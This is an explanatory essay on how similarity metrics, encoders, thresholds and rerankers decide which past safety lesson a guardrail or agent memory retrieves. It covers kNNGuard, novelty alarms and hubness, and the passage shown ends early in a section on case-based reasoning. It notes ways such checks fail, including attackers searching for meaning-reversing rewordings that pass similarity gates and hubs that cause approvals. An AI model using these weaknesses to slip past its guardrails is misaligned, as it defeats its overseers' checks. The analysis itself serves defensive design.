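# How the Choice of Similarity Metric Decides Which Past Safety Lessons an AI Applies

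## How a system finds a past case and applies it

Many AI safety mechanisms judge new situations by comparing them with past cases. A past case is an earlier situation stored with the verdict or lesson that came out of it, and the collection of past cases is called a case library. When a new situation arrives, the mechanism uses a similarity metric, a rule that scores how alike two situations are, to find the closest past case. It then reuses that case's verdict, or raises an alarm if no case is close. Some chatbot content filters, some novelty alarms on image classifiers, and the memories of many AI agents (language models that act through software tools) work this way. Computer scientists called this general idea case-based reasoning long before language models existed.

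Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers is asked to delete the staging database, which is part of the copy of the system where engineers test changes before release. The agent's library holds two lessons. Lesson A, from a clean-up job, is that deleting test tables is routine and the agent can go ahead. Lesson B, from a production outage caused by someone revoking a database credential that several services shared, is that the agent should check what else depends on a resource before removing it.

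Lesson A looks like the better match because it and the request both involve database deletions in a test environment. But if a production service reads from the staging database, lesson B is the one that matters, and the wording of the request doesn't show this. Surface similarity is likeness in wording, topic or appearance, while structural similarity is likeness in the relations or causes that make a lesson apply. Wrongly applying A is also the more serious mistake, because it could take down production, whereas applying B needlessly adds only a few minutes of checking.

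### From a record to a shortlist

The process starts when a person or a program writes the case down, well before the request. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. Details left out at the writing stage tend to stay lost. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats this as a hard limit, because later processing cannot reliably recover unrecorded evidence. If the outage record in the example had read "credential revoked, credential restored, ticket closed", no metric could have found the advice about dependencies in it.

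Next, the designer chooses which text to compare, called the key. It could be the raw request, the full record of the case or a summary. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) presents a game-playing agent that can use either of two keys: the board position exactly as the game engine prints it, or a short description of the position that a language model writes first. The description requires an extra model call on every move, but it is meant to give similar keys to positions that have the same strategic content in different notation. *MemComposer* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple baseline for customer service that compares only the user's first message with the first messages of stored tasks. With this baseline, the server agent would match one short sentence against the opening sentences of old tickets.

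The newest message is often a poor search query. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and needs the crash log from two sessions ago, which may share almost no words with the question. To improve the search, the system could have a language model rewrite the query, run several queries and merge the results, or add the agent's current subgoal to the query.

An encoder then turns each key into an embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Encoders are models trained so that related texts tend to get nearby lists. One small general-purpose encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, produces 384 numbers per text, while one of the models in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* defaults to 1,536. Encoders also limit input length. In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) notes that the MiniLM encoder drops everything after 256 tokens (words or fragments of words).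 If a long incident report had its warning in the last paragraph, the encoder would drop the warning before any comparison. Embeddings need not come from a separate encoder. kNNGuard, the filter Ronchetti examines, also uses the internal activations of a language model as it reads the prompt.

The system now scores the new embedding against the stored ones and makes a shortlist. It can take the k nearest neighbours, which are the k stored cases with the closest scores, or keep every case that meets a threshold. If the library has nothing useful in it, a search for the k nearest still returns k cases, however distant, whereas a threshold can return none. Rada and Lisý take eight neighbours and reserve roughly half the places for moves with good outcomes and half for the rest, so that a run of lost games does not fill the shortlist.

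Some systems add a reranker, a second, slower model that processes the new situation and a retrieved case together and assesses whether the case applies. *MemReranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this two-stage design as the usual one in agent memory. In the full reranking version used in *The Retriever Should Remember* (Feng, Ding and Fan, 2026), embedding similarity first selects 200 memories, a language model scores each one's relevance from 0 to 1, and the best 10 or 20 go forward. The encoder processed the request and lesson B separately, whereas a reranker processes both texts together and may detect that other services could depend on a staging database. It can do this only if the first stage shortlisted lesson B.

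### What "closest" means

Three formulas do most of the work. Take two embeddings u and v, each a list of n numbers.

- The dot product multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results: u·v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ. The length of a vector, written ‖u‖, is the square root of u·u.
- Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two points: ‖u − v‖ = √((u₁ − v₁)² + … + (uₙ − vₙ)²). Lower means closer.
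- Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths: cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). It runs from −1 to 1, higher means closer, and it depends only on the angle between the vectors.

For vectors of length 1, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance always produce the same ranking. The squared distance is ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v, which equals 2 − 2cos(u, v) when both lengths are 1, so the distance falls as the cosine rises. The dot product then equals the cosine, so it gives the same ranking too. OpenAI's embeddings all have length 1, so OpenAI can recommend cosine similarity in its documentation and add that the choice of distance function typically matters little. A threshold still has to be set for the metric in use, since a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.45.

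The metrics no longer agree when vectors have different lengths. For example, a simplified encoder might have only two axes. The first measures how much database wording a text contains, and the second measures how strongly the text conveys an irreversible effect on a shared resource. (Real encoders have hundreds of axes, none labeled like these.) The request to delete the staging database is at (4, 1) because it has plenty of database wording but barely hints at shared consequences. Lesson A, a one-line note, is at (1, 0), and Lesson B is at (3, 3).

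| Measure | Lesson A | Lesson B | Closer to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.86 | A |
| Euclidean distance | 3.16 | 2.24 | B |
| Dot product | 4 | 15 | B |
| Cosine, first axis shrunk to a fifth | 0.62 | 0.89 | B |
| Euclidean, first axis shrunk to a fifth | 1.17 | 2.01 | A |

The request and the lessons are the same in the first two rows. The agent finds the lesson that deletion is routine when it uses cosine similarity, and the lesson to check for dependencies when it uses Euclidean distance.

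A points in almost the same direction as the request and loses on Euclidean distance largely because its vector is short. That has little to do with whether its advice applies, so this result is not an argument for Euclidean distance. Scaling all three vectors to length 1 changes the distances to 0.24 for A and 0.53 for B, so A wins again, as the formula requires. Shrinking the first axis to a fifth, which gives database vocabulary less weight, makes B the closer match under cosine but A the closer match under Euclidean distance. A sensible-looking correction can therefore improve retrieval under one formula and worsen it under another.

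"The similarity metric" is therefore shorthand for several choices:

- which text, image or action record gets compared;
- which encoder turns it into numbers, and where that encoder cuts off a long input;
- whether anything rescales the numbers afterwards, by weighting some axes or setting every length to 1;
- which distance or score compares the results.

The number of neighbours, the threshold and the reranker are further choices that determine how the system uses the scores. A software library often supplies defaults for most of these choices. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.embeddings.basic*, a reference page for the search component of a guardrail toolkit, lists the MiniLM encoder, vectors of length 1, exact cosine search and up to 20 results as defaults. (A guardrail is a separate check that allows or blocks a model's input, output or action.) The default configuration in NVIDIA's *embedding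 search providers* sets no search threshold. These defaults are reasonable for finding related text, but a developer who keeps them has fixed most of a safety-relevant rule without considering which lesson the system should apply.

### Alarm, copy or consult

Once the scores exist, a system can do one of three quite different things with them.

A system can raise an alarm when no past case is close to the new one, using only the distance and not the stored verdicts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applies this to images to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source or class than the data a system was built on. The method scales every embedding to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data. If that distance exceeds a cutoff, the image counts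 as unfamiliar. Using the k-th neighbour, say the fiftieth, prevents one stray training image nearby from making a strange input seem familiar.

Designers set the cutoff using only familiar data, typically so that 95% of it passes. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the k-th-neighbour distance for each of n reference points, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position n(1 − α), where α is the share of familiar inputs the designer is willing to flag by mistake. With 1,000 points and α = 0.05, that is the 950th distance. This alarm would probably not go off for the server agent, because Lesson A is very close, with a cosine of 0.97. The alarm cannot detect that Lesson A may be the wrong lesson.

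A system can instead copy the nearest verdict, treating the past case as a precedent, or a reason to decide the new case the same way. kNNGuard stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts and takes a vote among the 13 nearest to the new one. Each vote is weighted by 1 divided by its cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity), and the risk score is the rejected prompts' share of the total weight. Suppose the same rule is applied to the two lessons, with A as "allow" and B as "block". Their cosine distances from the request are about 0.030 and 0.143, so their weights are roughly 33 and 7 and the risk score is 7/40, or about 0.17. The deletion would still go through under any ordinary threshold, even though the system found and counted lesson B.

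A system that copies from a past case can include a fallback for weak matches. With one setting documented in NVIDIA's *nemo_microservices.types.shared_params.user_messages_config*, the system labels a user's message using embeddings alone. If the similarity falls below a threshold, the system uses a fallback label chosen by the developer, or passes the message to the language model if there is no such label. This helps when the library contains nothing similar, but not in the staging database example, where the match is strong but misleading.

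The last option is to show the retrieved cases to a model that decides. Rada and Lisý put retrieved moves into the model's prompt, some as plays to emulate and others as mistakes to avoid. An earlier review of each game labels every move separately, so a sound move from a lost game still appears as a good example. The deciding model doesn't have to follow the metric's ranking. If the server agent retrieves two cases, it sees both A and B whichever formula ranks them, and a capable model may well work out that B applies. If it retrieves one case by cosine, it sees only A. Xie and colleagues illustrate the same failure with two memories, where the more similar one misses a permission problem that is critical to the task.

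*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* separates four things that must go right in this third arrangement: the record survives in storage, it reaches the model's context, the model uses it, and the result improves. The similarity metric mainly affects whether the record reaches the context, so it has less influence on the outcome here than when the system copies a verdict outright. Still, a case that never reaches the context cannot affect the later steps.

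### How researchers score these systems

A guardrail makes a false refusal when it blocks a harmless request. It would do this if it applied lesson B as a flat prohibition to a scratch table that nothing else uses. Most systems trade false refusals against missed harms by moving a threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt filter that turns an embedding into a probability of harm. Blocking everything above 0.03 stops more prompts but may increase false refusals. Raising the threshold to 0.50 reduces false refusals but may let some harmful prompts through.

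Researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a score before anyone picks a threshold. It is the chance that the score ranks a random positive above a random negative, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a guardrail gives two harmful prompts risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Five of the six harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 would still miss one of the two harmful prompts and block a harmless one. A good AUROC therefore doesn't guarantee a good threshold, and a good threshold is harder to find when scores bunch together. Li and colleagues complain that some standard rerankers produce scores that cluster near zero, which leaves little room to place a threshold.

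Work on novelty alarms often also reports FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that the alarm accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Lower is better. If the alarm accepts 30 out of 100 OOD images at that setting, FPR95 is 30%. The name can be confusing because "positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an OOD input that the alarm accepted. In work on guardrails, "positive" usually means harmful, and a false positive is a false refusal.

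All of these numbers were measured on a particular set of inputs. A threshold that worked well on them can fail under distribution shift, which is a change between the situations a system was built on and those it meets in use. The change can be as ordinary as input length. In Ronchetti's example, a library of prompts no longer than 256 tokens is used to judge inputs of more than 1,000. The server agent would face a shift if it had collected all its lessons on test systems and then received permission to work on production, where the word "delete" looks the same but a deletion can do far more harm.

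## Theory of what an embedding similarity score measures

Developers train real encoders on pairs of texts or images that they choose as matches, rather than choosing the axes themselves as in the staging database example. Training moves the members of each pair closer together and mismatched items further apart, so what a similarity score measures depends first on which pairs the developers chose.

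### Learning closeness from pairs

Most current encoders learn at least partly by minimizing a contrastive loss, which is low when matches score higher than mismatches. The usual form, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018). For a query q with a match p and mismatches n₁, n₂ and so on, the loss is

−log( e^(s(q,p)/τ) / [ e^(s(q,p)/τ) + e^(s(q,n₁)/τ) + e^(s(q,n₂)/τ) + … ] )

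Here s is the similarity score and τ, the temperature, is a small positive constant. The fraction acts as the probability of picking the true match from the candidates. With cosine similarity as s and τ = 0.05, a match scoring 0.80 against mismatches scoring 0.60 and 0.20 gives a probability of 0.98 and a loss of about 0.02. If the first mismatch scores 0.79 instead, the probability drops to 0.55 and the loss rises to 0.60, so the next training step pushes that mismatch away. If training never includes a mismatch that scores so close to the match, the loss is already near zero and training does little to teach the model finer distinctions.

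Many of the mismatches are members of other pairs in the same training batch. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage with a large number of possibly noisy pairs, and a second in which many examples also include a hard negative, a wrong answer that resembles the right one. The matches tend to be kinds of pairs that are plentiful on the web. *Multilingual E5 Text Embeddings* (2024) lists section titles with their passages, Reddit comments with replies, Stack Exchange questions with answers, paper titles with abstracts, and sentences with their translations. Each pair is evidence that two texts belong together, but not that acting on one would do as much damage as acting on the other. For example, a forum question about deleting a staging database would be a good match for a reply that gives the command.

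An encoder can also learn from another model which texts to place close together. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) first trained their encoder almost entirely to reproduce the embeddings of the larger Gemini model, and added contrastive training later.

Van den Oord and colleagues also showed that, at the optimum of InfoNCE, the exponentiated score is proportional to p(x|c)/p(x), where p(x|c) is how often item x is the match for context c, and p(x) is how often x occurs overall. Suppose one kind of reply makes up 1 in 10,000 replies in the training data, but 1 in 100 replies to questions about deleting test tables. The ratio is 100, so this kind of reply should score high for such questions. A high score means that two things occur together much more often than by chance. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (2025) points out that an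 older method for learning word embeddings approximates the logarithm of the same ratio.

The derivation assumes that the score can fit every ratio and that training reaches the optimum. A cosine between two lists of a few hundred numbers cannot fit every ratio, so the result describes the target of training rather than the score any particular encoder produces. Van den Oord and colleagues also presented their method as a way to preserve mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) calls that connection rather loose and attributes the method's success to the learned ratios.

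A fixed score threshold may not work equally well for every query. The basic loss only compares candidates for the same query, so adding a constant to all of one query's scores doesn't change the loss. A score of 0.8 could therefore indicate a strong match for one request and a mediocre one for another. Schechter Vera and colleagues add small penalties during training to make absolute scores more comparable, specifically for tasks that use thresholds. This should help, but the scores still measure the same kind of match.

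### Why opposites can sit close together

Opposite instructions often appear in similar contexts. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) describes the same problem with single words. "Happy" and "sad" both occur with "person", "feeling" and "day", so methods that learn from shared contexts place them close together. Language models can still tell opposites apart. Diera and Scherp trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to sort word pairs by their relation, and at the best layer it identified 98% of antonym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs. But the model processed both words in one prompt, as a reranker does, whereas an encoder embeds each text separately and the metric then compares the embeddings.

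Cosine similarity scales two embeddings to length 1, multiplies their values on each axis, and adds the products. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) rotate word embeddings so that many axes have a readable meaning, which leaves all the cosines unchanged. "Ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485, and a single axis about the spectrum contributes 0.296 of it.

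Cosine similarity gives no axis priority. Suppose two vectors of length 1 match on every axis except one, where the first has a value of +0.14 and the second −0.14. Their cosine is 1 − 2 × 0.14², or about 0.96. For scale, "ultraviolet" has a value of about 0.14 on an axis about viruses. So even an encoder with a dedicated axis for harm could score two texts with opposite consequences as nearly identical, if harm were as minor a part of each text as viruses are of "ultraviolet".

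Does contrastive training at least push the encoder to separate such texts? Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves that the push can be very weak. Lo studies models that match images with captions, and asks what a model loses by ignoring which word goes with which, so that "a red car and a blue dog" scores the same as "a blue car and a red dog". The increase in loss is at most

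(π + π′) log 2 + a small remainder,

where π is the share of training mismatches that are deliberate swaps, π′ is the share that contain the same words by accident, and the remainder shrinks as other mismatches become easier. If π and π′ together come to 1 in 10,000, the penalty for ignoring word arrangement is at most about 0.00007 plus the remainder. "Back up the database, then delete it" and "delete the database, then back it up" differ in much the same way as the two captions.

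The theorem covers any scoring model, deep or not, though Lo proves it for a simplified loss with one mismatch per example. It limits how much a model gains from learning the distinction but doesn't rule out learning it. With unlimited capacity, the best possible model does learn it.

A metric that keeps paraphrases together also has less room to separate texts with the same words. Lo considers two captions that differ only by swapped words. If both have a cosine of at least 1 − δ with a neutral list of their contents, an image's similarity to the correct caption can exceed its similarity to the other by at most 2√(2δ), or 0.4 for δ = 0.02. But when Lo measured the text encoders of 18 released image–caption models, the distance between swapped captions was only about 25–35% of this limit, which suggests that the training incentive is a bigger problem than the geometry. The model that came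 closest to the limit, NegCLIP, had trained on swapped captions as mismatches.

Developers could make a metric sensitive to harm the same way, by training on pairs of requests that look alike but have opposite consequences. Someone would have to collect these pairs, and training on safety labels can also lead an encoder to discard details that are irrelevant to the labels but necessary for a novelty alarm to work.

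### The rescaling result

A separate problem arises when designers train embeddings with one formula and compare them with another. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove it for matrix factorization, a simple method behind many recommender systems. X is a table with one row per user and one column per item. The model learns two matrices, A and B, so that XABᵀ approximates X. Each row of B is an item's embedding, each row of XA is a user's embedding, and the dot product of the two is the predicted score. Training minimizes

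‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

where the second term discourages large values and λ sets its strength.

Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, where D is any diagonal matrix with positive entries, rescales each axis of the user embeddings and does the reverse to the item embeddings. The product stays the same, since AD(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ. The loss depends on A and B only through that product, so neither the loss nor any prediction changes. The cosines between items can change, because scaling the axes by different amounts can alter the angles between the item embeddings.

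Rescaling embeddings can change the cosine similarity between items without changing their dot products with users. For example, a user at (1, 2) has dot products of 5 and 1 with items at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the two items have a cosine of 0.8. Dividing the items' first coordinate by 3 and multiplying the user's by 3 moves the user to (3, 2) and the items to (1, 1) and (1, −1). The dot products are still 5 and 1, but the items' cosine is now 0. Multiplying the items' original first coordinate by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 also preserves the dot products, but gives a cosine of 0.98. The training data do not determine which cosine is right, because the loss is the same in all three cases.

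Steck and colleagues' most extreme case has as many axes as items. The best product then has the form VSVᵀ, where S is diagonal and V is a square matrix whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. One valid solution is A = VS and B = V, which gives every pair of distinct items a cosine of exactly zero, so by this measure no item resembles any other. Another valid solution, A = V and B = VS, gives identical recommendations but generally different cosines.

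The result depends on the penalty term. If the penalty applies to the user and item embeddings separately, rescaling them changes the loss. Only rotations leave the loss unchanged, and they don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues note that the cosines are then unique but may still not be the best measure of similarity in meaning.

Their proof covers only linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, where several kinds of regularization scale the axes in ways nobody chose. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested the idea on two small neural networks by inserting a linear transformation after a hidden layer and undoing it in the next, which left the predictions unchanged. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, cosines changed by 0.13 on average, and the overlap between the old and new lists of ten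 nearest neighbours was 0.72, measured as shared items divided by all items on either list. So roughly 1.6 of the ten neighbours changed, or 16%, fewer than the 28% Cain gives. The experiment shows that a network's predictions don't determine its neighbours. Because Cain inserted the distortions deliberately, it doesn't show whether ordinary training produces distortions of this size.

The best reply is to train on cosine similarity from the start, which Steck and colleagues also recommend. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that if every item embedding must have length 1 during training, the optimizer can't rescale the axes, because that would change the lengths. The proof overlooks some special arrangements. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 keeps items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) at length 1 but raises their cosine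 from 0 to 0.5. Such an arrangement is very unlikely when many items point in varied directions, so I would treat the reply as sound in practice.

Gemini Embedding 2 and EmbeddingGemma 2 both compute their contrastive losses on cosine similarity, so the rescaling result isn't a serious objection to using cosine with encoders like these. It still matters for vectors from a model trained for something else. As Bouhsine accepts, scaling such vectors to length 1 afterwards doesn't undo earlier distortions. This problem can affect kNNGuard, which uses a language model's internal activations, and a novelty alarm built on the features of an ordinary classifier. Even when training determines the cosine scores, they still reflect training pairs that were chosen without regard to harm.

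### When copying a verdict is safe

Suppose each situation x has a level of harm h(x) between 0 and 1. A system that copies the verdict of a past case c relies on h(x) being close to h(c). A Lipschitz condition would guarantee this. It requires that harm change by at most some fixed amount L per unit of distance, so that

|h(x) − h(c)| ≤ L × distance(x, c).

With a small L, a nearby case is a safe guide. With a large L, the inequality can allow any difference at all.

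A single pair of texts can show that L is large. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports two opposite instructions about a clinical trial drug whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.9608. If the embeddings have length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × 0.9608), or 0.28. If one instruction is harmless and the other fully harmful, harm changes by 1 over that distance, so L is at least 1/0.28, or about 3.6.

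Frias also scored 15 faithful rewrites of other instructions with the same encoder. The lowest-scoring rewrite had a cosine of 0.87 with its original, a distance of 0.51. The guarantee limits the difference in harm between the two to at most 3.6 × 0.51, or 1.8. Harm can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out.

| Cosine similarity | Distance | Largest change in harm allowed when L = 3.6 |
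|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 0.96 | 0.28 | 1 (no guarantee) |
| 0.87 | 0.51 | 1 (no guarantee) |

If a system blocks anything with a harm level above 0.5, a completely harmless past case can justify allowing a new situation only if the cosine similarity between them is about 0.99 or more. A threshold that strict would reject many ordinary rewordings. Lowering the threshold lets in rewordings that reverse the meaning, and an attacker can search for those.

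A copied verdict can still be right when the guarantee is empty, because the condition concerns the worst case and most neighbours could have the right verdict. L may also be much smaller in some regions of the space than in others, but this is hard to establish. Any sample of pairs gives only a lower bound on L, since the next pair could be worse, so testing alone can't certify that copying is safe. Voting among several neighbours doesn't improve the guarantee either, because the additional neighbours are further away.

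No finite L exists if two incident reports have the same embedding but differ in harm. This can happen when the reports differ only after the point where the encoder cuts off its input. The staging database is a worse case because the same request can be harmless on Monday and disastrous on Friday, and no encoder can distinguish the two cases unless the key includes the fact that changed.

### How many shortlists an embedding can produce

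A system that retrieves several past cases must rank the right combination highest. The server agent, for example, would do best with lessons A and B together. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of dimensions in an embedding limits how many different combinations can be ranked highest.

Their theorem takes n documents with embeddings of length 1 in d dimensions. It assumes that for every possible set of k documents, some query scores all of them higher than every other document, by a gap of at least 2γ. The number of possible sets, written C(n, k), then satisfies

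C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d.

The proof is a packing argument. Queries that retrieve different sets with this gap must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. These balls all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes gives the limit.

With γ = 0.1, retrieving any 10 documents out of a million takes at least 52 dimensions, and retrieving any 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Safety libraries are usually far smaller than web search indexes. By the same formula, retrieving any 13 of kNNGuard's 100 prompts takes at least 16 dimensions, and even the small MiniLM encoder has 384. The number needed in practice can be higher than these minimums. When Weller and colleagues optimized the vectors directly, without using language, retrieving any 2 of 100 documents took more than 18 dimensions, compared with a theoretical minimum of 4.

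They then built a test called LIMIT. Its documents are short lists of things a person likes, and its queries ask who likes a particular thing. Exactly two documents answer each query. The full version has 50,000 documents, but all the answers come from the same 46, in nearly every possible pairing. The single-vector encoders they tested scored below 20% recall at 100, meaning that the first 100 results contained less than a fifth of the correct documents. Even when the library held only the 46 relevant documents, the encoders didn't return every answer in the top 20.

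Other methods did much better. BM25, a standard keyword search, came close to a perfect score on the full test. However, its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when synonyms replaced the original words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 documents and 1,000 queries at once, answered every query correctly. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026), which stores many vectors per text, finds 91.4% of the correct documents in its top two on the small version, compared with 19.0% to 54.3% for single-vector models.

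LIMIT is weaker evidence about dimension than it first appears. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version when the vectors are optimized directly, but encoders with up to 4,096 dimensions failed on it, so something other than a shortage of dimensions must explain those failures.

Later theory supports this. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient for the largest possible gap, up to a constant factor. This number grows very slowly with the size of the library. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a library of any size. The second result has little practical value because, with 1,000 documents and k = 2, the construction guarantees a gap of only about 10⁻¹³, which rounding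 errors could erase.

These theorems show that suitable vectors exist, but not whether training can find them. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 20 datasets by keeping the document embeddings fixed and searching directly for the best possible vector for each query. These vectors retrieved more than 95% of the correct documents on nearly all the datasets, while trained query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%.

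The gap was large on BRIGHT, a benchmark where the right document often shares few keywords with the question, which makes it the closest of these tests to finding lesson B. Two encoders fine-tuned on BRIGHT retrieved 96% and 98% of the correct documents for their training queries, but only 15% and 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues also construct a task that a small neural network could solve perfectly but that a broad class of learning methods would need exponentially many steps to learn. The task is artificial, so it proves that such barriers can exist, but not that one explains the BRIGHT results.

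Dimension still matters in some settings. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) examined 500 failed product searches by hand and attributed 40.2% of them to too few dimensions. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) derives a law relating retrieval performance to embedding dimension and model size. For a library of a few hundred safety lessons, though, learning the right query vector looks harder than providing enough dimensions.

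Nested conditions may be an exception. Lo analyzes encoders that build a vector for a whole statement by repeatedly combining the vectors of its parts. With D levels that each combine b parts, swapping two of the innermost parts changes the cosine by only 2/b^D. With two parts per level, that is 0.25 at three levels and 0.06 at five. In Lo's simulations with 512 dimensions, noise hid the difference beyond two levels. An instruction such as "delete the table unless a service that reads from it is still running" already nests one condition inside another. This formula applies only to encoders that combine parts this way, and a deep encoder might not do so.

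### Hubs

A library can also contain a hub, a past case that is among the nearest neighbours of many unrelated requests. The tendency of a space to produce hubs, called hubness, follows partly from arithmetic. If all embeddings have length 1 and m is the average of the request embeddings, then the average cosine between a stored case y and the requests is exactly y·m. If the requests are spread evenly in all directions, m is close to zero and no case has an advantage. If they lean in a common direction, any case that leans the same way gets a higher score with almost every request.

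In high dimensions, a case with a slightly higher average similarity to requests can be retrieved far more often than the others, because the scores of unrelated texts are close together. Cosines between random directions in 384 dimensions have a standard deviation of only about 0.05. Suppose one case in a library of 1,000 has an average cosine of 0.1 with incoming requests and the rest average zero. If scores vary around these averages as they would for random directions, that case is the nearest neighbour of roughly one request in ten, compared with one in a thousand if its average were also zero.

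A hub does the most damage in a system that copies verdicts from the lessons it retrieves. If a vague lesson such as "routine request, go ahead" became a hub, the system would approve many requests only because of the geometry of the embedding space. A hub could also prevent a novelty alarm from triggering, because it could be fairly close to inputs that resemble nothing else in the library.

The identity for the average holds for any encoder whose embeddings have length 1. The theory doesn't determine how often hubs appear, because that depends on how a particular encoder spreads its embeddings. Schechter Vera and colleagues note that embedding spaces often form narrow cones, the condition that favors hubs. They add a training term that pushes random pairs toward a cosine of zero. This should reduce hubness on data like the training data, but a company's server requests all concern similar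 things, so their embeddings may still cluster around one direction. A designer can check for hubs by searching the library with a sample of real requests and counting how often each past case appears among the nearest neighbours.

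## Precedent in law, case-based reasoning and human memory

Lawyers, philosophers and psychologists studied how past cases bear on new ones long before encoders existed. Some doubted that a single score could measure similarity.

### Similar in what respect?

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He complained that calling two things similar conveys almost no information until someone specifies how they are similar.

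Counting shared properties doesn't solve this problem if any way of grouping things counts as a property. In a collection of n things, any two belong together to 2ⁿ⁻² groups. With four incident reports, each pair belongs to four groups: the pair alone, the pair plus either of the other reports, and all four. Every pair therefore shares the same number of properties, and no pair is more alike than any other until someone decides that some groupings matter more.

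In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a spectator may notice shape and color, the pilot cares about weight, and the passenger cares about destination and ownership, so they would disagree about which bags are most alike. Similarly, an engineer who wants to copy a deletion command and one who wants to avoid an outage would pick different lessons for the request to delete the staging database.

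The counting argument works only if every grouping, however arbitrary, counts as a property. If we compare things only on a short list of properties relevant to some purpose, similarity has a definite meaning for that purpose. But someone still has to choose the list. With an embedding, the training pairs determine which properties matter, and the metric then uses those properties for every request, regardless of purpose.

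Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed a formula that makes these choices visible. His contrast model describes each thing as a set of features. If a has the features A and b has the features B, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

The set A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more.

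Suppose the request to delete the staging database has four features: database, deletion, test environment, and other services depend on it. Lesson A has the first three. Lesson B has database, credential, production, and other services depend on it. Let θ = 1 and α = β = 0.5. If every feature has a salience of 1, lesson A scores 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and lesson B scores 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. If the dependency has a salience of 4, lesson A drops to 1 and lesson B rises to 3. Lesson B overtakes lesson A when the dependency's salience exceeds about 2.7. Unlike an embedding, the formula has a single number for this salience that a safety engineer could inspect and raise. This works only if someone has already discovered the dependency and listed it.

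The model also predicts that similarity can depend on direction. People who judge how similar a is to b tend to focus on a, so α is larger than β and a's distinctive features lower the similarity more than b's do. A less prominent thing should then seem more similar to a prominent one than the other way round. Tversky tested this on Israeli students with 21 pairs of countries. For one pair, 66 of 69 students preferred to say that North Korea is similar to Red China rather than the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the same 21 pairs in opposite orders, and the average rating was significantly higher when the less prominent country came first.

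Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and the dot product give the same value in both directions, so they can't represent asymmetric similarity unless the encoder embeds requests and stored cases differently. Direction matters for safety because a dangerous feature that appears only in the new request can make a past approval useless as a guide, while an extra detail in the stored case is often harmless. Tversky accepted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings.

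Using features still requires judgment, though. *On the similarity of features* argues that people identify features by judging similarity. Someone who says that deleting a database and revoking a credential both "remove something that others depend on" has already seen the analogy. In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner add that comparing two things helps determine which features count. Unlike an encoder, a reranker can adjust to the comparison in this way.

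### Similar problems, similar solutions

Case-based reasoning turned these ideas into working software. Aamodt and Plaza, in a 1994 survey called *Case-Based Reasoning*, described it as a cycle of four steps:

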